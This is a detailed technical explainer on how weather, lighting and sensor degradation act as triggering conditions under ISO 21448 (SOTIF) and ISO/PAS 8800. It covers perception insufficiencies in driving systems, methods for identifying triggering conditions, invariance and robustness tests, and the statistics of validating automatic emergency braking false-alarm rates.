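# Weather, lighting and sensor degradation as triggering conditions under ISO 21448 (SOTIF) and ISO/PAS 8800

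## Triggering conditions, perception insufficiencies and the two standards

ISO 21448, published in 2022, is an international standard for road vehicles on hazards that arise without any part of the vehicle failing. It covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from a driving system's limitations or from errors in its specification. Automatic braking, lane keeping and automated driving rely on cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and on software, much of it now neural networks, that turns the signals into a model of the road. Glare, fog, rain, darkness or a dirty lens can exceed what this equipment can handle, which makes them triggering conditions under the standard. ISO/PAS 8800, a companion document published in December 2024, extends the approach to vehicle components built with artificial intelligence.

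### From low sun to a collision

Suppose a car with automatic emergency braking is travelling west on a motorway shortly before sunset, and another car has stopped in its lane. The camera behind the windscreen has no fault, but sunlight scatters in the lens and the glass and washes out the part of the image where the stopped car appears. The detection network finds no vehicle there, so the car does not brake and the two cars collide.

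*Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD* (2025) examines low sun for a fixed camera that watches the area behind a truck reversing to a loading dock. Low sun is laborious to specify because glare often comes from light at oblique angles, near the edge of the camera's field of view or just outside it, and the angles vary with the lens, its coatings and the brightness of the source. The test conditions therefore include the sun's position relative to the camera, with the sun 6° above the horizon in a driving simulator and 9° above it in a set-up with a scale-model truck. The paper gives the simulator results little weight for glare and calls for high-fidelity tests instead.

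The cause-and-effect model in ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), fits each step of the motorway case. It defines a triggering condition as a "specific condition of a scenario" that initiates a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. In the motorway case, the low sun is only part of that condition. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) points out that the triggering condition for a missed object includes the object itself and whatever else keeps the detector from finding it, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance, so low sun over an empty road triggers nothing. ISO 21448 also allows for several conditions that build up gradually, which describes a sinking sun or thickening fog better than the word "trigger" does.

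A triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency, and ISO 21448 defines two kinds. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability, such as a camera that cannot render a dark car beside a very bright sun, or a network whose detection rate drops in washed-out images. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or error in the specification. For example, the developers may not have specified that the system must detect stopped vehicles when the sun is below 10°, and so did not design or test for it. Both kinds can contribute to the same collision, but a better camera does not fix an incomplete requirement, so they need different remedies.

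A functional insufficiency can cause no harm until driving conditions change. In *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024), Conrad and Schildbach describe a cruise control whose radar has too narrow a field of view for bends. This does no harm on a straight road. On a curve, the radar detects a slower vehicle ahead late, so the car brakes late and runs into the back of it. A long record of uneventful driving on straight roads is therefore poor evidence of how the same radar will perform on bends.

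In the low-sun case, the network outputs an object list that omits the stopped car. ISO 21448 calls such a wrong result from one element of the system an output insufficiency. The car may still brake if a radar also covers the lane and the software combines both sensors properly. The standard therefore distinguishes a single-point insufficiency, which leads directly to hazardous behaviour, from a multiple-point insufficiency, which does so only together with insufficiencies in other elements. Perception insufficiency is a convenient term for any shortfall in sensing or in interpreting sensor data, and it covers most of the weather and lighting problems in this field.

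Hazardous behaviour is behaviour of the whole vehicle, in this case its failure to brake. Harm, meaning injury to people, occurs only if something is in the way and nobody regains control in time. With driver assistance, the driver is supposed to regain control, so the standard also considers drivers who are inattentive or asleep. It classes this as indirect misuse, because it does not cause the system's error but removes the person who could have corrected it. A camera that monitors the driver is meant to detect such misuse, but it has insufficiencies and triggering conditions of its own. A low sun, for example, could in principle cause both cameras to fail on the same stretch of road.

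Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, found that hazardous behaviour is defined neither in ISO 21448 nor in ISO 26262, from which ISO 21448 borrows much of its vocabulary. The figures explain the term through functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, but the definitions of both already rely on hazardous behaviour, so the explanation is circular. They propose defining it as behaviour of the functionality that can lead to a hazard, where a hazard is a potential source of harm. Because of this gap in the standards, one manufacturer might count braking half a second late as hazardous and another as merely uncomfortable, and the two would then report different failure rates from identical recordings. ISO's notes on the acceptance criterion, the level of remaining risk that a developer must show has not been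 exceeded, offer a possible remedy, since they allow the criterion to include physical parameters that fix when a behaviour counts as hazardous.

### Faults, insufficiencies and AI components

A loose connector or a programming error that corrupted the image could also have left the stopped car undetected. These faults fall under ISO 26262, the older functional safety standard, which covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 assumes that developers deal with faults under that standard, and covers the hazards that remain when everything works as built.

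The distinction between functional insufficiencies and systematic faults is partly a convention. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, but gives a practical reason for keeping them apart: ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and addresses deviations from it, whereas for a camera in low sun the safety of the intended function is itself in doubt. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes two drawbacks of this separation. Developers have to keep two sets of activities and documents consistent, and some problems fit neither set well. Its example is sensor noise, for which it found no way to validate a safety concept under ISO 26262. Dirt or ice on a lens is also a borderline case, since it impairs the sensor without breaking any of its parts.

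A component with no special safety requirements under ISO 26262 can still contribute to a hazard that needs attention under ISO 21448. ISO 26262 rates hazards by severity, exposure (how often the relevant situation arises) and controllability. Hazards with low enough combined ratings are labelled QM (quality management) and carry no special safety requirements. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) examined a hands-off driving function that should switch on only where perception software finds the lane markings and road layout suitable. Because the driver remains responsible, the fault analysis rated unintended activation as QM. A SOTIF analysis of the same function found a hazard with severity and controllability both at level 2 on a scale from 0 to 3, which under ISO 21448 calls for an assessment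 of the remaining risk. Abbaspour and colleagues work at Qualcomm, which supplies such systems, and their case is a worked example with an assumed risk estimate, not a record of accidents. It is still enough to refute the practice they object to, dropping QM components from the safety analysis altogether.

ISO/PAS 8800 is a Publicly Available Specification, a type of ISO document below a full International Standard. It covers both malfunctions and functional insufficiencies of AI systems. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), developers handle the first by adapting ISO 26262 and the second by extending ISO 21448. ISO/PAS 8800 also applies to AI that isn't used for perception. For example, an engine control unit that uses AI to tune its performance falls under ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448, because its safe operation does not depend on awareness of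 the surroundings.

Hazard analysis is still done under the two older standards. In the motorway example, developers working under ISO 21448 identify "the car does not brake for a stopped vehicle" as a dangerous event. Under ISO/PAS 8800 they then turn this into requirements on the detection network and its data, and assemble evidence that the network meets them. ISO/PAS 8800 sets out principles for a project-specific assurance argument, a structured case that links a safety claim to the evidence for it. It gives no detailed list of what makes a network safe enough, because AI applications vary too much and the technology changes too fast. The strength of the argument therefore depends largely on which tests a developer chooses and how well they fit the claim.

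### Known and unknown scenarios

A developer can test only the conditions that somebody has thought of or come across. ISO 21448 accounts for this limit by sorting driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. The examples below vary the low-sun case.

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | Area 1: the sun is high, and tests show that the system detects the stopped car | Area 4: a mix of light and road surface that nobody has considered, and that the system would handle |
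| **Hazardous** | Area 2: the sun is low and straight ahead, and tests show that the system misses the car | Area 3: low sun reflects off a road still wet from a shower, and nobody has tried it |

The aim is to shrink the two hazardous areas. A scenario in Area 3 must be found before anyone can address it, and finding it moves it to Area 2. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes this sequence for simulated scenes. When a generated layout makes the navigation software violate a safety boundary, the tool flags it as a case from Area 3, engineers record it as known, and a successful countermeasure moves it into Area 1. The size of Area 3 is by definition uncertain, so finding ten new hazardous scenarios in a month may mean that the search is going well or that many remain.

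Four clauses of ISO 21448 cover most of this work. Under Clause 7, developers identify potential functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions and estimate whether the system's response to them is acceptable. If the response is not acceptable, they change the function under Clause 8 by improving the system, restricting its use, handing control to the driver or guarding against misuse. Under Clause 10, they evaluate known scenarios, checking sensing, planning and actuation separately and then testing the integrated system. Clause 11 covers the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) summarises the standard as requiring test results to show that this risk also meets the acceptance criteria.

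ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), the draft voted on before publication, included area numbers in its headings. Clause 10 covered "known hazardous scenarios (Area 2)" and Clause 11 covered Area 3. The published headings refer only to known and unknown scenarios. The broader wording makes sense because developers often cannot tell whether a scenario is hazardous before they evaluate it.

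### Invariance tests and robustness tests

Developers regularly use two kinds of test to examine how a network performs under changed conditions. The tests are easy to confuse, but they measure different things.

Let f be the network, x an input such as a camera image, and T_s a change of strength s, for instance added rain at s millimetres per hour. An invariance test compares the network with itself. It asks that the output stay nearly the same when the input changes in a way that should not matter:

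d( f(x), f(T_s(x)) ) ≤ ε

Here d measures the distance between two outputs and ε is the tolerance. For a network that sorts images into classes, d can be 0 if the class is unchanged and 1 if it is not. For one that estimates how far away a car is, d is the difference in metres between the two estimates. The rule is the simplest case of a metamorphic relation, a statement of how outputs must relate when an input changes in a known way. In other relations, the output must change in a specific way. For example, if the tester mirrors the image, the detected cars must swap sides.

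A robustness test compares the network with the truth. It takes a set of inputs whose correct answers y are known, applies the change, computes a score M and asks that this score stay above a threshold τ at every strength in a range:

M( f(T_s(x)), y ) ≥ τ for every s from 0 to s_max

The score for object detectors is often mean average precision (mAP), a number from 0 to 1 that combines how many objects the detector finds, how many of its detections are false and how accurately it locates the objects.

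A network can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose the stopped car is 80 metres away, and a detector puts it at 60 metres in clear weather and 58 in rain. The detector passes an invariance test with a tolerance of 3 metres, but it fails the robustness test because both estimates are badly wrong. A detector that misses every stopped car in all weather would also pass the invariance test. Another detector puts the car at 84 metres in clear weather and 78 in rain. It fails the invariance test because its estimates differ by 6 metres, but both are close enough to the true distance to pass a robustness test with a tolerance of 5 metres.

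The two tests do connect. If the correct answer is the same before and after the change, and d behaves like an ordinary distance, then the error on the changed input cannot exceed the error on the original plus the shift between the two outputs:

d( f(T_s(x)), y ) ≤ d( f(x), y ) + d( f(x), f(T_s(x)) )

A detector whose error is at most 4 metres in clear weather, and whose output shifts by at most 3 metres in rain, therefore has an error of at most 7 metres in rain, on the inputs tested. A robustness test needs a correct answer for every image, usually from human labelling or a second, better sensor. An invariance test is cheaper because it needs only the pair of outputs, so a developer can run it on large amounts of unlabelled driving footage. Combined with a smaller labelled set from good weather, it also gives some evidence of accuracy in bad weather, provided the labelled images resemble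 the unlabelled ones and the artificial rain resembles real rain.

Scores averaged over many images can hide changes in individual detections. If rain makes a detector miss ten cars it had found and, by chance, find ten it had missed, the average may not change, but an invariance test registers all twenty changes. Averaging over conditions hides even more. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) tests a lidar object detector against a performance target separately for each triggering condition, and a condition in which the detector falls short of the target counts as not verified, however good the overall figure. Each condition needs a minimum number of independent recorded sequences, which is hard to reach for rare weather. Developers can then set a separate detection threshold for each condition, but only if the vehicle can tell at run time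 which condition it is in. These results describe only the detector, and whether a missed object leads to hazardous behaviour also depends on tracking, sensor fusion and motion planning.

The upper end of the range, s_max, should be chosen as carefully as the threshold. *When and How Severely* (2026) added sensor noise to the input of driving models that plan a path from camera images, and looked for the strongest noise at which the error in the planned path stayed within a fixed budget. A single noise limit for all driving was stricter than necessary in four of six scenarios, so the paper proposes a separate limit for each scenario. It also proposes a cap on how often the noise leads to severe deviations, because a pass mark based on average error can miss a difference in risk between a disturbance that produces many small deviations and one that produces a few large ones.

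### When the information is gone

Both tests assume that the changed input still contains the information the network needs. If a pedestrian's coat changes from red to blue in daylight, the outline and position in the image stay the same, so the detector's output should not change. Light rain or a slight shift in brightness also leaves most of the information in place. But sufficiently dense fog makes the camera image uniformly grey, and no amount of training can enable a network to detect a car that the image doesn't show.

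Demanding invariance there would be a mistake. Take two clear images, x₁ with a stopped car in the lane and x₂ with the same lane empty, and suppose that fog turns both into the same grey image z. The network receives only z, so it gives the same output, f(z), in both cases. If f(z) were within ε of both f(x₁) and f(x₂), then f(x₁) and f(x₂) could differ by at most 2ε. With a small ε, the network would have to give almost the same answer for a blocked lane and a free one in perfect visibility. A useful network must therefore fail the test on at least one of the two images.

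There is no sharp border between conditions that make the correct answer harder to find, such as a black coat, and conditions that remove the information needed to find it, such as dense fog. A black coat on an unlit road removes most of the contrast but doesn't change the pedestrian's position. Low sun erases one patch of the image and leaves the rest intact. How much information remains also depends on which sensors feed the network, since radar may still return an echo from a car that fog has hidden from the camera. For each change, at each strength, a tester has to decide whether the correct answer can still be worked out from the input, and that decision belongs in the assurance argument along with the results. Otherwise a failed test may reflect an impossible demand, and a test range that stops too early may leave out conditions that a better network would have handled.

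Once the sensor information is gone, the vehicle should slow down, hand over to the driver or stop. ISO 21448 provides for this in Clause 8, which has headings on functional restrictions and on handing over authority, and in its concept of a fallback. ISO gives a sensor blocked by ice as an example that requires a response by the driver. Who performs the fallback depends on the level of automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Up to Level 2, the driver watches the road throughout. At Level 3, the driver may do other things but must be ready to take over. From Level 4, the system has to manage alone, usually by bringing the car to what the standard calls a minimal risk condition, such as a stop in a safe place. If the sensor data can no longer be guaranteed, Conrad and Schildbach's planning software hands over to the driver at Levels 1 to 3 and brings the vehicle to a safe state at Levels 4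 and 5.

Handing control to the driver does not always solve the problem. The low sun that blinds the camera also shines in the driver's eyes, and fog banks or spray from a truck can arrive within seconds, too fast for a driver who was reading to take over. A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work. A rule against operating outside the ODD does not settle what happens when the weather takes the system outside it. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that safety should include an acceptable response when an unforeseen condition or event forces the system out of its ODD at short notice. For perception, this means the system needs degradation detection, a function that recognises when the sensors no longer deliver enough information. This function needs a different kind of test, in which the detector's output may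 change as the fog thickens, but the warning or reduction in speed must follow reliably.

### Status of the documents

Both documents are voluntary, but regulation gives ISO 21448 some force. Putze and colleagues note that the UN rules on automated lane keeping require assessors to be competent in it, and that German rules accept compliance with it as a state-of-the-art safety assessment. Each document costs 227 Swiss francs, and ISO lists both as due for revision. ISO plans to replace the 2022 text of ISO 21448 with a second edition. Work on it began on 14 October 2025, according to DIN, the German standards institute, and reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026, according to ISO. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026. It has abandoned an earlier proposal to split the document into two specifications and plans a series of full International Standards instead. On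 7 October 2026 it registered ISO 8800-1, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, for definitions and concepts, and ISO 8800-2, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, for general requirements. Two technical reports, both begun on 2 June 2026, are also in preparation. DIN lists them as ISO/TR 25016, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, and ISO/TR 25026, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. ISO 26262 is also under revision, and the working draft of its vocabulary part reached its latest listed stage in March 2026, so the definitions that ISO 21448 borrows from it may also change.

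## A highway driving system: finding the conditions that defeat its sensors

ISO 21448 requires developers to identify triggering conditions but lets them choose the method. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020) identifies such conditions for a highway driving system. The study was written for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration and followed ISO/PAS 21448, the 2019 forerunner of the standard, which used the term "triggering events". ISO/PAS 21448 covered only driver assistance at Levels 1 and 2, so Becker and colleagues had to extend it to Level 3. They relied on analysis alone, without simulation or road tests.

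### The highway chauffeur and its hazards

The system, a generic "highway chauffeur", drives by itself on divided highways at up to 80 miles per hour (about 130 km/h), while the driver stays ready to take over. The analysis covers keeping the car centred in its lane and changing lanes. A camera behind the windscreen finds lane markings and objects, radars around the car measure the distance and speed of other vehicles, and satellite positioning and maps help locate the car. If the markings disappear, the system can follow the vehicle ahead or roadside landmarks for a while. Becker and colleagues left out lidar because few production cars carried it at the time, so their lists contain no lidar entries.

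They identified four hazards:

- H1: the car leaves its lane or the road while the system is engaged.
- H2: the car changes lanes into an occupied or obstructed space.
- H3: the car does not complete a lane change and stays between two lanes.
- H4: the system interferes with a more important safety system, such as emergency braking.

This list comes from systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a control problem and identifies when a command becomes unsafe. The analysts listed the commands the system can give, such as "change lanes at constant speed", and the circumstances that matter for each, such as whether the target lane is free. They then checked each combination for six ways the command could go wrong. In one resulting case, the car needs to change lanes because of a vehicle ahead but steers too late, which can lead to H3.

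To find what could cause such unsafe commands, they examined each component's known limits and 210 scenario variables. The variables came from the 2019 document, an earlier classification of operating conditions and the US database of fatal crashes. The crash database included conditions that a sensor engineer might overlook, such as crosswinds or a swerving vehicle ahead. However, it covers decades of crashes involving human drivers, so it is a weak guide to conditions that impair a radar but not a person.

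The result was 81 triggering events. Of these, 22 concern the driver and the controls, and 59 concern the limits of the technical system: 10 for the camera, 6 for the radar, 4 for positioning and maps, 35 for the algorithms and 4 for the system as a whole. Many of the 35 algorithm entries would not count as triggering conditions under the definition in the 2022 standard. For example, "The lane model algorithm may incorrectly determine the edges of features" describes an insufficiency but not the condition that exposes it. An appendix gives the actual circumstances, linking each entry to scenario variables and separating direct causes from factors that only make the situation harder.

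The total also depends on how finely the analysts divide the conditions, so a list of 59 is not necessarily more thorough than a list of 30. The 2019 document gave little guidance on how finely to divide them. Its examples range from the broad ("special road conditions" that produce false radar echoes) to the narrow (heavy woollen coats that affect ultrasonic sensors). Becker and colleagues show how their single entry on faint lane markings could be split into four or more, including one for the short markings at roadworks.

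### From rain and glare to a collision

One radar entry covers the film of water that rain, snow, slush or spray from another vehicle can leave on the antenna, weakening the signal or blocking it completely. Becker and colleagues name this film as a possible cause of the late lane change described above. The car then ends up between two lanes (H3), and the crash they expect on a multi-lane road is a rear-end collision with a stopped, slower or braking vehicle.

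A camera that performs poorly in low visibility could also cause the same late lane change. The appendix lists twelve direct causes for this entry, including rain, fog, blowing snow, dusk and darkness. Rain is also a direct cause for the radar entry, so it can weaken both sensors at the same time, when each should compensate for the other. The tables treat the two entries separately, and a developer who tested them one at a time could miss the combined effect.

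The report lists glare under a camera entry on light reflections and shadows, which it links to H1, H2 and H3. The entry's direct causes include bright sunlight, headlights, tunnels and tall buildings. Together, this entry and those for the lane-detection software describe how glare can lead to H1. Glare hides a lane marking, the software puts the lane boundary in the wrong place, and the car steers away from the centre of its lane. On a multi-lane road, the likely result is a sideswipe.

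The report also proposes 126 countermeasures, but most of their numbers are still to be determined. The lane software must work above a minimum light level and adapt within a set time when the car enters a tunnel. In rain, it must work up to a maximum level of noise in the camera image. Setting this limit may require data on how rain intensity affects the noise, according to the report. One measure only restates the goal, requiring the camera to operate in all weather.

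Other measures restrict the system when its confidence drops. If the lane software's confidence falls below a required level, the system stops changing lanes and, after a set time, returns control to the driver. The report's example is a threshold of 98 per cent with a tolerance of one second. This could also help in conditions that nobody has listed, provided that they lower the confidence. One estimate cited in the report allows 10 to 15 seconds for the handover. The handover has triggering events too, including sudden changes in the weather and a system that waits too long because it predicts that the weather will clear.

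### Deriving conditions from how sensors work

The variables listed for glare do not include a wet road, although low sun on wet asphalt can dazzle a camera. Xing, Jia and colleagues developed a method at Tongji University in Shanghai that can generate such combinations using an ontology, a structured catalogue of concepts and the relations between them (*An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency*, 2022).

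The method describes a triggering condition by its source, the stage of perception it disturbs and its effect on that stage. The error then carries through to later stages. For example, fog disturbs the light on its way to the camera, so the image loses contrast, a pedestrian's features disappear and the software fails to recognise the pedestrian. In other cases the image is good but the object is hard to recognise because something partly hides it or it resembles its background. Xing and colleagues give the example of a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, in which the camera system did not recognise a white trailer against a bright sky.

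One ontology divides the sources into objects that the vehicle must recognise, such as pedestrians, small things that it should ignore, such as leaves, and changes to the whole scene, such as rain or darkness. Another lists the stages of perception, which for lidar include the emission of the laser light, its passage through the air, its reflection and its return to the sensor. For each pairing of a source property with a stage, analysts assume the worst case and record how strongly the property affects the signal. They also consider relations between sources. For example, sunlight on a rain-covered road produces the wet-road glare missing from the US table. Finally, they rate how likely each condition is and how critical its effect would be.

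Xing and colleagues applied the method to a self-driving road sweeper that used a camera to recognise pedestrians and two lidars to detect kerbs and obstacles. They derived 87 conditions from seven sources and tested 20 of them on a campus road. Fifteen had an effect on the sweeper's behaviour, and in eight cases the behaviour was risky. Six of the 20 tests involved difficult light or a covered sensor, and four of these had an effect:

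| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Strong sunlight behind a pedestrian at nightfall | Risky behaviour |
| Street lamp behind a pedestrian at night | No effect reported |
| Fallen leaves on the camera | Risky behaviour |
| Water droplets on the camera | Hesitant braking |
| Fallen leaves on the lidar | No effect reported |
| Water droplets on the lidar | Near collision |

With the sun behind the pedestrian, the camera failed to identify a person and the lidar registered a stationary obstacle. The sweeper therefore tried to drive around someone who might start walking, when it should have stopped and waited. Leaves on the camera had the same result, and the sweeper kept driving because it could not monitor whether its sensors were working. Water on the lidar bent the laser beams, and the safety driver had to step in. The paper describes this case and one other as near collisions in its results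 but as collisions in its conclusion.

These tests show that the method finds conditions that matter in practice, but not that it finds more than a group of experts would, since nobody drew up an expert list for the same sweeper. The 20 conditions were also chosen as typical ones, so the share that had an effect is weak evidence about the other 67. The slow sweeper, which does not combine its camera and lidar data, should also be easier to mislead than the highway chauffeur. Xing and colleagues consider a theoretical analysis of recognition algorithms impractical and rely on general features such as texture, colour and shape, so the method can miss a neural network failure that has no obvious connection to any of these.

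### Finding conditions in recorded data

Recorded driving data can reveal failures that neither experts nor an analysis of sensor physics would predict. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch et al., 2021) combines such data with expert knowledge in a Bayesian network, a model that links variables through probabilities. Experts choose the conditions in the network and the links between them, and the data supply the probabilities. A statistical test then picks out scenes that may contain something new. Experts examine these scenes, suggest possible triggering conditions, add them to the network and run the test again.

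Suppose, as a simplified example with invented numbers, that the network predicts the detector will miss 5 per cent of vehicles in light rain, but the detector misses six of the 20 vehicles in a recorded scene. If the misses were independent, the probability of six or more would be about 1 in 3,000. Either the misses were a rare coincidence or something other than the rain contributed to them. In a large dataset some scenes will look this unusual by chance, which is one reason for the second test.

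*Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (Adee, 2023) applied this approach to lidar vehicle detection on real-world data. The analysis covered weather, reflections and vehicles partly hidden behind others. It identified traffic density as a new triggering condition, an everyday circumstance that a search for exotic weather would have missed. An unusual scene can also have causes unrelated to the sensor. The possible explanations for one scene included cars loaded on a trailer and errors in the ground-truth labels.

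This approach can only discover conditions that appear in the recordings, so it will never pick out a snowy scene if nobody drove in snow. Adee lists rare events and the availability of labelled data among the work's limitations, and concludes that complete ignorance of some factor can never be ruled out for a vehicle in an open, changing environment.

### No list is demonstrably complete

Researchers have not settled on one method for finding these conditions. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) narrowed 1,014 search results to 51 papers published between 2018 and 2023. Their methods include variants of STPA, Bayesian networks, combinations of fault trees and event trees, and datasets of difficult scenes. Many depend on expert knowledge, which makes their results vary, and several have not been tried in real traffic. The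 review notes that a Bayesian method by Adee and colleagues models a single scene and does not capture how the surroundings change, a serious limit when the sun is setting or fog is thickening. More recent work, such as the 2026 framework that uses AI agents to generate simulated edge cases, automates part of the search, but a simulator can produce only the conditions it can represent.

None of these methods can show that its list is complete. Becker and colleagues say that theirs is not, and that no analysis is likely to capture every triggering event. Their 210 variables form 21,945 pairs, although some of the variables cannot occur together. Tests based on such a list have the same gaps. If the list omits wet-road glare, the system can pass every planned test and still fail when low sun reflects off a wet road.

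A single gap can matter a great deal, as a formula in the US report helps to show. It compares the risk from a triggering event with a limit F:

F ≥ P₁ × [P₂ × P₃ + (1 − P₂) × P₄]

P₁ is the probability of meeting the condition, and P₂ is the probability that the system does not notice its own error and so gives no alert. P₃ is the probability that the driver fails to prevent harm without an alert, and P₄ is the same probability with an alert. For lane changes, the report suggests comparing the total over all such events with the existing crash rate, 43 per billion miles on US highways. Suppose, using invented values, that an unlisted condition occurs once every 100,000 miles, that the system never notices the resulting error and that the driver fails to react half the time. If each of these failures caused a crash, the rate would be 5,000 per billion miles, more than 100 times the existing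 rate. The developer's calculation would leave this condition out because it is not listed.

The list is only part of the evidence under ISO 21448, which separately requires developers to evaluate unknown scenarios. The 2019 document already suggested long-term vehicle tests, fleet tests and randomised inputs for this purpose. Such tests can expose a condition that no analyst wrote down. They also check the earlier analysis. If the final validation drives keep turning up new hazardous scenarios, the developer has to go back to gathering data and requirements.

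This is a good response to the criticism that the standard relies on lists, but it does not remove the uncertainty. Randomised tests vary only the parameters that someone chose to include, and road tests reveal a rare combination of weather and light only if the car happens to encounter it. Changing the design to address a newly found condition can create new problems, so some tests may have to be repeated. Under the 2019 document, developers were expected to choose and justify a test length, and the industry experts interviewed by Becker and colleagues generally saw the lack of firmer guidance as a gap.

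## Automatic emergency braking: how much driving counts as evidence

The 2019 ISO/PAS 21448 left the length of road tests to the developer, but it included one worked calculation, in an annex on an acceptable false alarm rate for automatic emergency braking (AEB). In a false alarm, the car brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there, perhaps because a manhole cover returned a radar echo, and may be hit from behind.

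The example covers only false braking. A system that never brakes would pass, so missed braking, such as failing to brake for a pedestrian at night, needs its own target and tests.

### From crash statistics to a test distance

The calculation starts with an acceptance criterion, which is that people in a car with AEB should face no higher risk of a rear-end collision than in a car without it. The developer then derives a validation target, which ISO (2022) defines as a "value to argue that the acceptance criterion is met". A criterion might be one accident per so many kilometres, and the target might be an endurance run of a set length without hazardous behaviour.

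The method in the 2019 annex starts by estimating how often false braking leads to a collision. The example system brakes at up to 0.9 g, operates between 5 and 80 km/h and can reduce the speed by at most 50 km/h. False braking counts as hazardous if it lasts longer than 340 milliseconds. Developers simulate a second car following the first at the same speed, and vary the gap and the following driver's reaction time to find the share of false braking events that end in a collision. They then multiply this share by the average distance between rear-end collisions in the traffic statistics, separately for each range of speed limits.

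Suppose, with invented figures, that a rear-end collision happens every 10 million kilometres and that one false alarm in ten causes a collision. One false alarm per million kilometres would then cause as many collisions as already occur. That rate is a generous limit unless the system also prevents most of the existing collisions. A system that reached the limit and prevented only half of them would raise the total by 50 per cent.

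The 2022 edition kept an AEB example but moved it to Annex C, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, a study from the Technical University of Darmstadt and the supplier Continental, which funded it. In its simplest form, the newer example assumes that every false alarm causes a rear-end collision and compares false alarms with human rear-end collisions on that basis. This is stricter than the 2019 calculation. Developers can relax it by estimating how often another car is close behind, how often its driver cannot avoid the collision and how often the collision is severe enough to count.

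### What event-free driving shows

Suppose false alarms occur independently of each other at a constant average rate of λ per kilometre. The number of false alarms then follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of having none in n kilometres is:

P(no event) = e^(−λn)

The higher the rate, the less likely an event-free drive becomes. At confidence C, the developer rules out every rate at which the probability of such a drive is below 1 − C. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 1 − C and solving for λ gives the highest rate that remains:

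λ_max = −ln(1 − C) / n

After n kilometres without an event, the event rate is at most about 3/n per kilometre at 95 per cent confidence, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. The developer therefore needs about 3 million event-free kilometres to show a rate of no more than one event per million kilometres, or about 4.6 million at 99 per cent confidence.

Both editions use this formula, but the standard prescribes no confidence level. According to the 2019 text, driving the target interval once, here a million kilometres, gives 63 per cent confidence. The Darmstadt study gives 67 per cent for the standard's example, but its factor of 4.6 for moving to 99 per cent matches 63 per cent.

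A confidence of 95 per cent does not mean that the system is 95 per cent likely to be good enough. It means that a system exactly at the limit would pass by luck in one test out of 20. The test also fails many systems that are better than the limit, as the same formula shows:

| True rate of false alarms | Chance of 3 million km without one |
|---|---|
| 1 per 1 million km | 5% |
| 1 per 2 million km | 22% |
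| 1 per 10 million km | 74% |
| 1 per 28 million km | 90% |

A developer can plan for one permitted event, which raises the distance to about 4.7 million kilometres. This has to be decided before the test starts, because extending a failed test gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck. If a false alarm occurs in a test that permits no events, the developer has to correct the system and start again. According to the 2019 document, the additional distance required after an early event can exceed the original requirement.

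### Driving only where the events happen

Most of those 3 million kilometres would be in good weather. If false alarms happen only in a rare condition, a developer can save a great deal of driving by testing in that condition. Take dense fog, and let p be its share of all kilometres:

λ = p × λ_fog + (1 − p) × λ_other

Suppose that fog makes up 0.5 per cent of driving and that false alarms happen only in fog, so that λ_other is zero. A million kilometres of driving then include 5,000 kilometres of fog, so the target of one event per million kilometres is equivalent to one event per 5,000 kilometres in fog. About 15,000 event-free kilometres in fog are enough to show that the system meets this target at 95 per cent confidence.

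An ordinary test of 3 million kilometres would be 200 times as long but contain about the same 15,000 kilometres of fog, and the rest of the driving could not have produced an event. The 2019 annex includes a sample data collection plan in which fog makes up 5 per cent. Under that plan, a developer would reach 15,000 kilometres of fog after 300,000 kilometres in total.

According to the Darmstadt study, the 2022 edition contains a similar calculation for late or missed detections. The calculation multiplies the frequency of a triggering condition by the probability of hazardous behaviour when the condition is present. Developers can estimate the two factors separately, but the chances of error add up, so if each estimate has a 2.5 per cent chance of being too low, the combined result has 95 per cent confidence.

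The share of driving that takes place in fog is an estimate. If weather records showed only that it is at most 0.8 per cent, at 97.5 per cent confidence, the permitted rate would fall to one event per 8,000 kilometres in fog. Testing for that rate at the same confidence would take about 29,500 kilometres, almost twice the original figure.

### Conditions for the saving

The fog in the test also has to match the fog that customers will drive in. Suppose false alarms happen only in the thickest tenth of that fog. A representative 15,000 kilometres of fog driving would include 1,500 kilometres in the thickest fog, but a test that mostly found thin morning mist might include only 300. A test with no false alarms would then be compatible with an overall rate of five per million kilometres, five times the target.

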